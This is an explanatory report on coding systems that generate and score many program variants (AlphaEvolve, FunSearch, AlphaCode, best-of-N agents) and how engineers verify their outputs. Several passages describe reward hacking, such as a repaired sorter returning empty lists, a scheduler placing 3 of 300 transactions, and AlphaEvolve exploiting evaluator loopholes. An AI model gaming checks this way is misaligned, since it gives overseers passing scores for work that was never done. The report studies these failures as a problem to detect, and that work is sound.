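# Coding models that generate and test many program variants: how reliable the results are and how engineers check them

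## What these systems do and why checking them is hard

Some AI coding systems write hundreds or thousands of versions of a program, run each version through automatic tests and return the one that scores best. Engineers and mathematicians use them when a better program justifies a long search. Examples include a faster routine for a graphics processor, a scheduling rule for a data centre, and a program that constructs a geometric object larger than any on record. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best documented of these systems, and Google Cloud has offered it to customers since July 2026. Several open-source systems work similarly.

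With a coding assistant, an engineer describes a task, a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next) writes one answer, and the engineer reads it, tries it and asks for changes. In a search, a second program checks each version instead, and it may check thousands. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which a model writes programs, the system scores them and keeps the best, and the model edits those for the next round. Other systems skip the editing and ask for many fresh attempts at the same task. Either way, people read very little of the output. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study of mathematicians working with AlphaEvolve, reports that a run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs,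 often thousands of lines long.

In this report, a candidate is one program version that the model writes during a search. The evaluator is the code that runs a candidate, checks it and returns one or more numerical scores, which the system uses to rank candidates. The correctness check is the part of the evaluator that rejects candidates that give wrong results. Another part measures speed or quality.

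Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues describe an evaluator only a few lines long in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. Their system, FunSearch, looked for large cap sets, which are collections of points in a special kind of grid with no three on a line. The evaluator checks whether the collection a program proposes is a cap set. If it is, the program's score is the number of points. If not, the evaluator returns nothing and the system discards the program. Problems like this, which are hard to solve but easy to evaluate, suit this kind of search very well. Most engineering tasks are less clear-cut, and the person who wants the program has to work out what to measure. Google Cloud makes customers responsible for designing and building the evaluator, according to its *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*.

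### A sorting function and three candidates

Suppose a company has a function that sorts lists of numbers in ascending order and wants a faster one. The search starts from a working program, called the seed program, which here is the company's existing function. An engineer writes an evaluator that gives each candidate program lists of up to eight numbers, compares its output with the right answers, rejects it if it makes a mistake, and ranks the remaining candidates by speed. After thousands of candidates, three are still being considered.

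Merge sort, the seed, splits a list in half, sorts each half and merges the two. It sorts lists of any length correctly, but the splitting and copying make it slow on short ones. Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and slides each into place. It also sorts lists of any length correctly, and it is quick on short ones. The eight-item sorter uses a fixed series of compare-and-swap steps for each length up to eight (19 steps are enough for eight numbers). On a longer list, it sorts the first eight numbers and leaves the rest where they were. The times below are invented, but their order is plausible.

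| Candidate | Lists of up to eight | Longer lists | Average time in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge sort (seed) | Right | Right | 280 nanoseconds |
| Insertion sort | Right | Right | 120 nanoseconds |
| Eight-item sorter | Right | Wrong | 40 nanoseconds |

The evaluator picks the eight-item sorter. Given the nine numbers 5, 3, 8, 1, 9, 2, 7, 6, 4, that program sorts only the first eight and returns 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 4.

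A wrong program that passes the tests is a false positive. The evaluator did not malfunction here, and more tests of the same kind would not help. Eight different numbers have 40,320 possible orders. A computer can try them all in a moment, and the eight-item sorter would pass every time. Testing every order quickly becomes impractical as lists get longer. Twenty numbers have about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> orders, which would take some 77 years to test at a billion lists a second. Evaluators therefore test only a sample, sometimes a very small one. In *Evolving a New Feature for a Working Program* (2011), an experiment that bred sorting programs, each program's basic score came from three lists, of 10, 30 and 50 numbers, and a program counted as working once it had a perfect score.

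One remedy is a held-out test, which is a test or data set that the engineer keeps out of the search and uses only to judge its result. To catch the eight-item sorter, the test would need to include lists of more than eight numbers, not just new lists of the same lengths.

A sorting program can also pass its tests without sorting anything. A correct sorting program must put its output in order and return exactly the items it was given. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers, describes how MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg, an automatic program repair system, on a faulty sorting program. The tests measured only whether the output was in order. GenProg's "repaired" program passed by returning an empty list every time, since an empty list has no items out of order.

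That program was an exploit, meaning that it earned a high score without doing the intended task. Researchers also call this reward hacking. Current systems produce exploits too. In tests by Oved and colleagues, one top-scoring scheduler placed only 3 of 300 transactions. The eight-item sorter is a milder case. It sorts every list in the evaluator, and its problem is probably better described as overfitting, where improvement on the cases used in the search does not carry over to new ones.

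### What the evidence has to establish

If the engineer reports that the search found a sorting function seven times faster than the old one, it is still unclear whether the function is correct, whether the speedup is real, whether it holds on new inputs, and whether a person could check any of this.

When one program replaces another, correctness usually means equivalence: the optimised program gives the same results as the original on every allowed input. A sorter built for up to eight items is equivalent to merge sort if the surrounding software never passes it more than eight numbers. But if it has to sort customer records by surname, it may fail even on short lists, because merge sort normally keeps two Smiths in their original order and a fixed series of swaps may not. The engineer therefore has to know what the rest of the software relies on, which may never have been written down.

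A single input list on which two programs give different outputs shows that they are not equivalent. Passing tests establish equivalence only if they cover every allowed input or come with an argument that the untested inputs behave like the tested ones. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) reported the same problem in mathematics in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. Some of their problems required a condition, such as a function staying positive, to hold everywhere, but an evaluator could check only a discrete version of it. AlphaEvolve sometimes found a loophole in the approximation instead of a genuine solution.

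A correct program may still be no faster than the one it replaces. Timings vary from run to run, and a search returns the best of many readings, so the winner may only look faster. If a thousand candidates all run at the same speed and timing errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2%, the best of them will on average look about 6.5% faster than it is. Bäuerle and colleagues describe a related problem in AlphaEvolve, where the score may creep upward by chance without real progress.

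*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a better score can come from a new algorithm, from retuning the numbers in an old one, from recombining ideas already available to the model, or from overfitting to the evaluator. A retuned number may be useful, but an engineer who mistakes it for a new algorithm will expect too much of it elsewhere.

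A program can be correct and still lose its speed advantage on new inputs. Suppose the engineer spots the fault in the eight-item sorter and adds long lists to the correctness check, but keeps timing only the short ones. The search now returns insertion sort, which sorts every list correctly. On eight numbers, insertion sort needs up to 28 comparisons and merge sort up to 17, but insertion sort is faster because it avoids the splitting and copying. On a thousand numbers, insertion sort needs up to 499,500 comparisons and merge sort up to 8,977. Insertion sort is then far slower, so a company with long lists would be worse off using it.

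When Georgiev and colleagues want a construction that works at every size, they run each program over a range of sizes and score it by its average result. This rewards programs with a general method, but sizes outside the range remain untested.

Finally, engineers ordinarily read a program before deciding whether to put it into service. The flaw in the eight-item sorter is easy to spot by checking what happens to a ninth number. Real winning programs can be much longer. FunSearch evolved functions of up to 10 or 20 lines, AlphaEvolve can evolve files of hundreds of lines, and the programs that Bäuerle and colleagues describe often run to thousands.

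Reading short programs can be useful. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that one of FunSearch's functions treated the coordinates of a problem in a highly symmetric way, and they used this observation to build better constructions. Georgiev and colleagues, by contrast, found the programs from AlphaEvolve's usual search mode hard to interpret. They could accept this because they wanted the mathematical object that the program found, which they could study on its own. A company that wants a sorting function has no separate object to study, because it will use the program itself, on lists that nobody has seen yet.

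### Choosing a score and leaving the method open

A programmer who writes a sorting function chooses its method and can explain the choice, but an engineer who sets up a search chooses only the score and gets whatever method the top-scoring candidate uses. The eight-item sorter meets every requirement in the evaluator. It fails on longer lists because the engineer had that requirement in mind but didn't write it into the evaluator.

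This division of labour is older than language models. In *Genetic Programming*, Koza (1997) traces it to Arthur Samuel's 1959 question of how to get computers to do what needs doing without telling them exactly how. Genetic programming addresses this question with a procedure modelled on animal breeding. It starts with thousands or millions of random programs, runs each one and gives it a fitness score. It then breeds the next generation from the better programs by swapping pieces between two of them or replacing a random piece of one. Random edits to code seldom help, because a small change can alter what the whole program does.

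Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, compared a language model with random mutation by planting up to five bugs in a short program and counting how often a single edit repaired them all. Random mutation never repaired all five in 100,000 attempts, but a small language model trained on programmers' changes to real code did. FunSearch (2023) drew on the order of a million programs from its model. Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly (2024), in *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model*, described the general design, which keeps the evolutionary steps of genetic programming but carries them out by prompting a language model.

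The language model makes the edits more sensible, but the score still determines which of them survive. This is one reason the winning program may surprise the people who asked for it. Lehman, Clune and colleagues write that for many programs, even ones the researchers wrote themselves, the only way to know the outcome is to run them. They also observe that a loophole in the score is often easier to find than the behaviour the researcher wanted. Their 32 published cases include many loopholes, but also solutions better than the researchers had thought possible. An engineer therefore cannot tell from surprise alone whether an unexpected winner is a discovery or a fault.

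The engineer also receives the winning program without most of its history. Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs of four evolutionary systems, with 100 rounds of search per run, and traced every final winner back to its seed. The line of descent was short, with a median of six steps on mathematical tasks and four on competitive programming problems. Most of each run went into branches that contributed nothing to the final program. Those branches could show an engineer which alternatives failed and which edits raised the score, but only if the system keeps them and someone has time to look. An engineer can ask a colleague what a piece of unusual code was meant to do, but a program found by search comes with a score and whatever comments the model wrote.

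## Independent sampling: many attempts filtered by tests

The simplest way to get many candidate programs is to give a language model the same task description repeatedly. The model writes a program one token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) at a time and chooses each token partly at random, so repeated requests usually produce different programs. The sampling is independent because the model writes each candidate without seeing the others or their test results.

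### AlphaCode: from a million programs to ten

The classic example is AlphaCode, which DeepMind built for programming contests and described in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022). Entrants in these contests read a problem statement with one or two example tests, write a program, and submit it to a server that runs a much larger set of hidden tests.

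AlphaCode generates up to a million programs for each problem. To make them differ, it writes half in Python and half in C++, and adds randomly chosen topic tags and difficulty ratings to the problem description. It then runs every program on the example tests and discards those that fail. With the largest model, an average of 0.73% of programs passed, or about 7,300 in a million. The share varied greatly between problems, and on about one problem in ten, no program passed.

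Thousands of surviving programs are still too many, because Li and colleagues allowed only ten submissions per problem, and many of the programs are the same solution written differently. A separate model, trained to write test inputs, produces new inputs for the problem. AlphaCode runs the surviving programs on these inputs, whose correct outputs are unknown, and groups together the programs that give identical outputs. It submits one program from the largest group, then one from the next largest, and so on up to ten. Li and colleagues suggest that this order works best because correct programs tend to behave alike, while incorrect ones can be wrong in many ways.

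In the earlier example, merge sort and insertion sort would be in the same group. The eight-item sorter would be in that group too, unless one of the new inputs was a longer list that it failed to sort.

With this procedure, the largest model solved 21.0% of the validation problems from 1,000 samples each, 26.2% from 10,000, 31.8% from 100,000 and 34.2% from a million. The gain was 13 percentage points for a thousand times as many samples. Grouping accounted for a small part of the result, since the model still solved 31.8% from a million samples with the example tests alone. Without any filtering, extra samples did not help, because ten programs picked at random from a million are no better than ten picked from a thousand.

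### What pass@k measures

Researchers usually report the success of repeated sampling as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. The standard way of estimating it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's early Codex models. Drawing k programs for each task and seeing whether any of them passes would give a noisy figure. Chen, Tworek and colleagues instead draw a larger number of samples, n, and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate how often a random choice of k programs out of the n would include at least one correct program:

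pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of choices that contain only wrong programs.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for a task and two are correct. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to choose three of the ten, and C(8, 3) = 56 of these include only wrong programs. Pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 78%. Pass@9 is 100%, since only eight of the programs are wrong. The simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)<sup>k</sup>, gives 49% for three samples. It allows the same program to be drawn twice, and its estimates are too low on average. A published pass@k is the average of the pass@k values for all the tasks in a benchmark.

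An engineer who has three of those programs but can't tell which are correct will pick a correct one 20% of the time, the same as if the model had written only one. The 53% is higher because pass@k assumes that an oracle, meaning a perfect judge, makes the choice.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that they wrote by hand. A version with extra training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when an oracle used the tests to choose a program, and 44.5% when the researchers chose the program with the highest average probability per token, a rough measure of the model's confidence. The 77.5% may be too high, because it counts incorrect programs that pass the tests as correct.

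### Large Language Monkeys: finding a solution and recognising it

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) studied how repeated sampling affects coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves. For code, this is the same as pass@k. One of their benchmarks was SWE-bench Lite, which contains real issues from open-source projects. The model has to change the project's code so that its tests pass. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each. With 250 attempts per issue, coverage reached 56%, while the best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt.

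Coverage often grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples. On SWE-bench Lite, it rose by about 17 percentage points for each tenfold increase in samples. Repeated sampling could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for a total of $10.80, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

These software results are based on the assumption that the tests used to grade the attempts are also available for choosing among them. In SWE-bench, these tests come from the developers who fixed the issue. An engineer with an unfixed bug may have tests for the rest of the program but seldom has a complete set for the repair.

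To see what happens without such tests, Brown and colleagues turned to mathematics word problems, where running the answer can't show whether it is correct. On the MATH benchmark, the coverage of a small Llama model rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. To choose one answer per problem, they tried taking the most common answer, taking the one that a reward model (a model trained to score answers) rated highest, and combining the two. Over the same range of samples, the method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems answered correctly.

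Taking the most common answer fails on problems that a model solves only after thousands of samples, because correct answers to those problems are too rare to win a vote. The reward model's failure is harder to justify. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to easier word problems and found over 90% of it sound, so a better judge would have had valid reasoning to recognize.

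Tests can also reject correct programs, so a system that filters by them may discard a correct solution. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of problems had tests that gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same program. In CodeContests, the contest problems that Li and colleagues assembled for AlphaCode, 35 of 122 problems had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests. Some of those problems allowed several correct answers, but the tests accepted only one.

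### Choosing without an oracle

An engineer who already has tests should use them first, because running a test takes little compute and a failure usually gives a definite reason to reject a program. The other selection methods are for choosing among the programs that pass, or for tasks that came without tests.

One way to filter programs is to have the model write the tests. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) asks the same model for candidate programs and for test cases, each with an input and an expected output. The model gets some of the expected outputs wrong, so CodeT considers how many programs agree as well as how many tests they pass. It groups programs that pass exactly the same tests, then scores each group by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they pass. The paper's example is a function that squares a number. Two programs pass the same three tests,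 so their group scores 2 × 3 = 6. Another program passes four tests, but no other program passes the same four, so it scores 1 × 4 = 4. CodeT returns one of the two programs in the higher-scoring group.

Selecting programs by agreement assumes that wrong programs seldom agree by chance. This is reasonable for slips but much less so for misreadings of the task. If a model takes "sort in order" to mean descending order when ascending was intended, it may write many programs that sort that way, along with tests that expect descending lists, and the largest and highest-scoring group will be wrong.

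AlphaCode's grouping also relies on agreement, but needs only test inputs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on HumanEval with the strongest Codex model they had. A single sample was right 47.0% of the time, their version of AlphaCode's grouping raised this to 55.1%, and CodeT raised it to 65.8%. The model-written expected outputs therefore helped, despite their mistakes, but producing them takes additional computation. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) used CodeT for comparison and allowed up to 500 generated tests per short problem, but only 100 on a benchmark with longer problems, where generating tests took much more computation.

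A large set of tests does little to help choose between the leading candidates if most of the tests give the same result for all of them. *Test Time Scaling for Code Generation* (2025) describes a system that generates inputs based on the candidates it is comparing, then runs the candidates on those inputs to see how they differ. For example, if two sorting programs behave differently only on lists of more than eight numbers, a single nine-number list could reveal a difference that thousands of shorter lists would miss.

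A judge model is the most flexible choice because it can assess things that nobody has written a test for. *FunDM* (2026) measured one on recorded attempts by coding agents at 100 software tasks. The judge, a model with about 8 billion parameters, read the task and the recent text of each attempt, then estimated the probability that the final code would pass the hidden tests. Choosing the attempt with the highest estimate solved 74 tasks, while choosing at random would have solved 54.9 on average. Every task had at least one successful attempt, so a perfect selector would have solved all 100. Ordinary work also includes tasks where every attempt fails, and a judge cannot solve those by choosing among the attempts.

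The table lists these results. The last column divides the improvement over a single sample by the improvement a perfect selector would have achieved. The models and tasks differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods.

| How the program was chosen | Tasks | One sample | Chosen sample | Perfect choice | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | HumanEval, 100 samples | 37.7% | 44.5% | 77.5% | 17% |
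| Largest group with the same outputs | HumanEval, 100 samples | 47.0% | 55.1% | 92.1% | 18% |
| CodeT | HumanEval, 100 samples | 47.0% | 65.8% | 92.1% | 42% |
| CodeT | CodeContests, 1,000 samples | 0.7% | 2.1% | 13.9% | 11% |
| Judge model | 100 recorded agent tasks | 54.9% | 74% | 100% | 42% |

On the hard contest problems, CodeT tripled the success rate but still missed most of the correct solutions the model had written. Few of the model's programs for these problems were correct, and a model that rarely solves a problem probably also struggles to write good tests for it.

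*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models favour their own output when they act as judges, which is a reason to use a judge from a different model family. How the candidates are presented to the judge may also matter. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) compared several ways of choosing or merging results and found that showing the model all the candidates in one list worked best.

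### Parallel attempts in coding agents

By 2026, a sample is often a coding agent's whole working session. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them, runs commands and reacts to the results, perhaps over hundreds of steps. Running several agents on one task is still independent sampling if they have no access to each other's work, even though each may revise its own program many times.

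Commercial tools offer independent sampling on a small scale. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N*, describes an option to run two, three or four independent attempts at a task in OpenAI's current Codex, a coding agent that shares its name with the 2021 models. OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in the forum post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, presents the feature as a way for users to explore solutions and pick one. *Worktrees*, part of the documentation for the coding tool Cursor, describes a command that gives the same task to several different models, each in its own copy of the project.

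These tools differ in how they choose a solution. In version 2.2, Cursor added a judge that waits for all the agents to finish, then recommends one solution and explains why. In version 3, according to Cursor, a parent agent comments on the results and the user picks. In the tool described in Mux's *Best of N*, the parent agent synthesises the strongest result from the other agents' output. This may combine good ideas from several attempts, but it can also produce a new program that none of the earlier test runs covered.

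Measurements of the gain vary widely. Many use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked software issues. *SWE-World* (2026) trained a model to simulate a test runner by reading a proposed fix and predicting the test report without running the code. One attempt per issue solved 55.0% of the issues, and using the simulated runner to choose from eight attempts raised this to 68.2%. Two older judges, choosing from the same eight attempts, reached 59.4% and 59.6%. *SWE-Master* (2026) used the same simulated runner to choose among its own agents' attempts and found that the runner's choices were close to those of a perfect selector.

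Other selectors got much less from extra attempts. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) tested three of them with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra model. Going from four attempts to eight changed the share of issues solved from 62.2% to 61.6% with the first selector, from 57.6% to 57.8% with the second, and from 63.0% to 62.8% with the third. The third selector scores each attempt against a list of criteria, and on 57.2% of the issues two or more attempts tied for its highest score.

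Part of the explanation is that a model's attempts tend to succeed on the same tasks and fail on the same tasks. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) collected 16 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified issue. A randomly chosen attempt by one of its models succeeded 22.6% of the time. If every issue had been equally difficult, that model would have solved 98% of them at least once in 16 attempts. It actually solved 51.4%, because many of its successes were repeat solutions to the same issues.

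A selector can help only when some attempts pass and others fail. In *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026), which also used 16 attempts per issue, all the attempts passed or all of them failed on about half the issues. The paper's selector, which used signals from inside the model, gained 4.7 to 5.0 percentage points on the remaining issues but only 2.2 to 2.9 overall. Using several different models, as Cursor's command does, may help if they fail on different tasks. In *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents*, more varied attempts also improved results.

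When the goal is better performance, the supplied tests may do little to help an engineer choose among attempts. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each task of adding a speed improvement to LLVM, a widely used toolkit for building compilers. With GPT 5.4, 63% of attempts passed the regression tests that came with the task, and 79% of tasks had at least one attempt that passed. Gemini 3 Flash did best on a stricter measure, which compared the benefit of each change with that of the human developer's change. It met that measure in 28% of attempts and at least once in 42% of tasks. Some changes passed the regression tests but made performance worse, so an engineer who chose by those tests alone could not count on picking a successful attempt in all of that 42%.

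A system can also choose between possible next steps during a session instead of between finished programs. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) does this only where it seems likely to help, at about 3.4% of steps. It raised one agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 75.47% to 77.20% and increased its cost by 9%. The gain is modest, but running a second complete session would roughly double the cost.

Choosing among attempts is much easier when an evaluator gives each one a numerical score, as in most searches that engineers run to make a program faster. The system keeps the highest-scoring attempt, and engineers only have to decide how many attempts are worth making. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) proves that the performance of independent sampling, measured in Elo points, improves in proportion to the logarithm of the computing used. Elo is the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead corresponds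 to odds of ten to one. Suppose one side keeps the best of ten attempts and the other makes a single attempt with the same model. The first side has the best of all eleven attempts ten times in eleven, which is odds of ten to one. A side with 100 attempts has the same advantage over a side with ten. Making ten times as many attempts, which takes ten times the computing, therefore adds 400 points.

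Each tenfold increase in the number of attempts may raise the best score by less than the one before. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten attempts is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above it, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above it.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, found that adding more independent agents and keeping the best attempt soon stopped improving results, even though a verifier scored every attempt. They compared ways of organizing 100 agents on 12 long tasks, including writing formal proofs and code for graphics processors. On 10 of the 12 tasks, ten separate teams of ten agents beat 100 agents working alone. The ten teams also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one. Each team worked independently, but its agents worked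 together, so one agent's useful idea could improve a teammate's program.

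## Evolutionary search: rewriting the best programs over many rounds

In evolutionary search, the model receives earlier programs with their scores and a prompt to improve on them. Gains can build up over many rounds because later programs can reuse a good idea from an earlier one, which isn't possible in independent sampling.

### The search loop

The loop that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve* is typical. An engineer supplies a seed program and an evaluator, and the system then works as follows:

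1. Score the seed program and store it in a database.
2. Choose a stored program to improve, called the parent, and a few others as inspiration.
3. Write a prompt that contains these programs, their scores and instructions for proposing a change.
4. Ask a language model for an edit to the parent, or for a complete rewrite.
5. Apply the change to make a new candidate.
6. Run the evaluator on the candidate.
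7. Store the candidate with its scores if it is correct and promising.
8. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the highest-scoring program.

Many of these steps run at once, so the system can request new candidates while it is still evaluating earlier ones.

The engineer puts a special comment before and after each part of the seed program that the model may change. The rest of the program stays fixed and connects the marked parts to the evaluator. In the sorting example, the engineer might mark the body of the sorting function but not the code that loads the customer records. The seed has to run, but it can be crude. Novikov and colleagues mention seeds made of one-line functions that return constants.

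For FunSearch, Romera-Paredes and colleagues used very simple prompts containing two stored programs, the lower-scoring one labelled version 0 and the other version 1. The prompt ended with the first line of an empty version 2, which the model completed. Two programs worked better than one, and adding more brought diminishing returns. AlphaEvolve's prompts can also include the scores, the programs' output, an explanation of the problem, equations and whole research papers. AlphaEvolve can vary the wording at random or have a model suggest better instructions, which it stores and evolves separately.

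To edit a program, the model quotes the exact passage to be replaced and writes the replacement, so it can change a few lines in a file of several hundred without copying out the rest. A complete rewrite suits short programs, or changes that affect almost every line. Large changes can also come from a series of edits. In one search for faster ways to multiply matrices, AlphaEvolve changed the seed program's optimiser, starting values and measure of error over 15 successive edits.

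### Choosing parents and keeping variety

The simplest rule for choosing a parent is to always take the best program so far. This works until every small change to that program makes it worse. The search is then stuck, even if a very different program would score higher.

Suppose the sorting evaluator now times both short and long lists. Insertion sort is faster on the short lists and merge sort on the long ones. A better program splits a long list as merge sort does, then uses insertion sort on the short pieces. Several standard programming libraries sort this way. A system that has kept both programs can show them to the model together, but one that kept only the higher-scoring program would have to rediscover the other before it could combine them.

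FunSearch preserves variety by dividing its programs among islands, which are separate populations that each start with a copy of the seed. The programs in a prompt all come from one island, and the new candidate goes back to the same island. Every four hours, FunSearch ranks the islands by their best program and empties the worse half. It restarts each empty island with the top program from a randomly chosen surviving island. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compare the islands to small experiments running side by side. The resets end stalled experiments and give the more promising ones longer to run.

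Within an island, FunSearch groups programs that have the same score on every test input. Insertion sort and merge sort would be in different groups even if their average scores were equal. To choose a parent, it first picks a group, with probability

P<sub>i</sub> = exp(s<sub>i</sub> / T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(s<sub>j</sub> / T)

Here s<sub>i</sub> is the group's overall score, and T is the temperature, which controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. If two groups score 10 and 9, the better one is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen at a temperature of 1, and 55 times as likely at 0.25. FunSearch lowers the temperature steadily as an island fills up, then raises it and repeats the cycle, so the search alternates between trying many groups and concentrating on the best. Once it has picked a group, FunSearch favours the shorter programs in it.

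MAP-Elites, an older method from evolutionary computing, keeps the best program of each kind. The engineer chooses some features, such as program length and memory use, and divides their possible values into a grid of cells. Each cell holds one program, and a new candidate replaces it only if it scores higher. Merge sort needs extra memory and insertion sort doesn't, so if memory use is a feature, the two would occupy different cells and never compete.

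Engineers have to choose the features with some care. Program length is easy to measure, but a long program and a short one may use the same algorithm, so a full grid can still contain very few different algorithms.

AlphaEvolve draws on both methods, but Novikov and colleagues describe its database only as inspired by a combination of islands and MAP-Elites, so other researchers have to work out the details themselves. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data, gives program length and code complexity as examples of the features it uses.

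### Evaluation in stages and on several metrics

AlphaEvolve lets the engineer arrange tests in stages of increasing difficulty, which avoids wasting a lot of computing on programs that fail at once. A candidate reaches the next stage only if it has done well enough in all the earlier ones. For a sorting function, the first stage might compile the program and try ten short lists, the second might check thousands of random lists of many lengths, and the third might time the program repeatedly on realistic data.

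If a full evaluation takes ten minutes, evaluating 1,000 candidates takes 167 hours of computing. If a ten-second first stage removes 90% of them, the total falls to about 19 hours. But an early stage may remove a program that would have done well later. For example, a first stage that ranked sorting functions by their speed on short lists would probably discard merge sort, whose advantage appears on long lists.

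Even when done in stages, evaluating a single program can require a lot of computation. Novikov and colleagues consider around 100 hours of computing per candidate feasible, spread over many machines so that each score doesn't take days.

An evaluator can also return several scores, such as speed, memory use and accuracy. The engineer can combine them into a weighted total, but must then decide in advance how much speed is worth how much memory. Alternatively, the search can keep the Pareto frontier, the set of programs that no other program beats on one metric while at least matching them on the rest. If the evaluator scores short and long lists separately, insertion sort and merge sort can both be on the frontier. A hybrid faster than both of them on both short and long lists would remove them from it.

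Novikov and colleagues found that using several metrics often improved the result even when they cared about only one. They suggest that programs that do well on different metrics tend to have different structures, which gives the model more varied examples to work from. AlphaEvolve can also use a separate language model to grade candidates on qualities that are difficult to measure by running them, such as simplicity, and either add the grade to the scores or reject candidates that fall short.

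### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

FunSearch worked on one small function at a time. In the cap set problem, fixed code built the set by repeatedly adding the highest-priority point that did not complete a line of three. The model wrote only the priority function, starting from one that gave every point the same value. Because the fixed code enforced the rule about lines, a bad priority function produced a small cap set instead of an invalid one.

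This search found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before, but only four of 140 runs found it. At that rate, a researcher would need about 24 runs for an even chance of finding it at least once. Results on other problems were much more repeatable. In online bin packing, where a program must place each item in a container before seeing the next, every run beat the standard methods.

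FunSearch's bin-packing program also beat best fit, a common rule, on larger problems than those used in the search. Best fit puts each item in the fullest container that has room for it. On test problems of the same size as those in the search, best fit used 5.81% more containers than a theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's program used 5.30% more. On the largest problems in the same collection, best fit used 4.94% more and FunSearch's program used 2.47% more. The programs were also short enough to understand. Several of them put an item in a tight space only if it filled the space almost completely, and otherwise chose a container with more room, to avoid leaving small gaps that nothing would fill.

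AlphaEvolve extended the method to much larger programs. The table follows the comparison that Novikov and colleagues published.

| | FunSearch (2023) | AlphaEvolve (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What the model changes | One function | A whole file |
| Length of evolved code | Up to 10–20 lines | Up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | Any |
| Evaluation of a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
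| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Language models | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | Benefits from the strongest available |
| Information in the prompt | Earlier programs only | Earlier programs, background and feedback |
| Metrics | One | Several |

Using fewer samples makes longer evaluations practical. If each evaluation takes 100 hours of computing, a thousand candidates take 100,000 hours, while a million would take 100 million. Each AlphaEvolve sample comes from a larger model and uses a longer prompt, so the table doesn't show that AlphaEvolve needs a thousand times less computing overall.

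Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve with individual parts removed. On matrix multiplication, results got worse without the background information, the evolved instructions, the larger models or the freedom to change the whole file. They also got worse when every prompt started again from the seed program.

The strongest model isn't always the best value. Georgiev and colleagues compared two models on a fairly easy problem in analysis. The cheaper model cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token, but needed about twice as many calls. If the calls were similar in length, it was roughly 7 to 15 times cheaper overall. On a harder problem, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that included some cheaper ones, perhaps because the cheaper models added variety.

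### Search mode and generaliser mode

An engineer who wants a mathematical object, such as a good arrangement of circles, can evolve a program that constructs it directly. Georgiev and colleagues usually evolved a program that searches for the object instead. In this search mode, each candidate program starts from the best object found so far and has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to search for a better one. Its score is the quality of the best object it finds.

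Calling a language model takes much longer than checking an object, so the advantage comes from having the model write a program, which may try millions of arrangements in 100 seconds. Broad searches make the largest gains early in the run, while the best programs later on make small adjustments to an object that is already good.

The final object may therefore come from a chain of programs, each starting from the previous one's output, so running only the winning program from scratch may not reproduce it. Anyone who wants to repeat the result needs the intermediate objects or the whole chain, but can check the final object without them.

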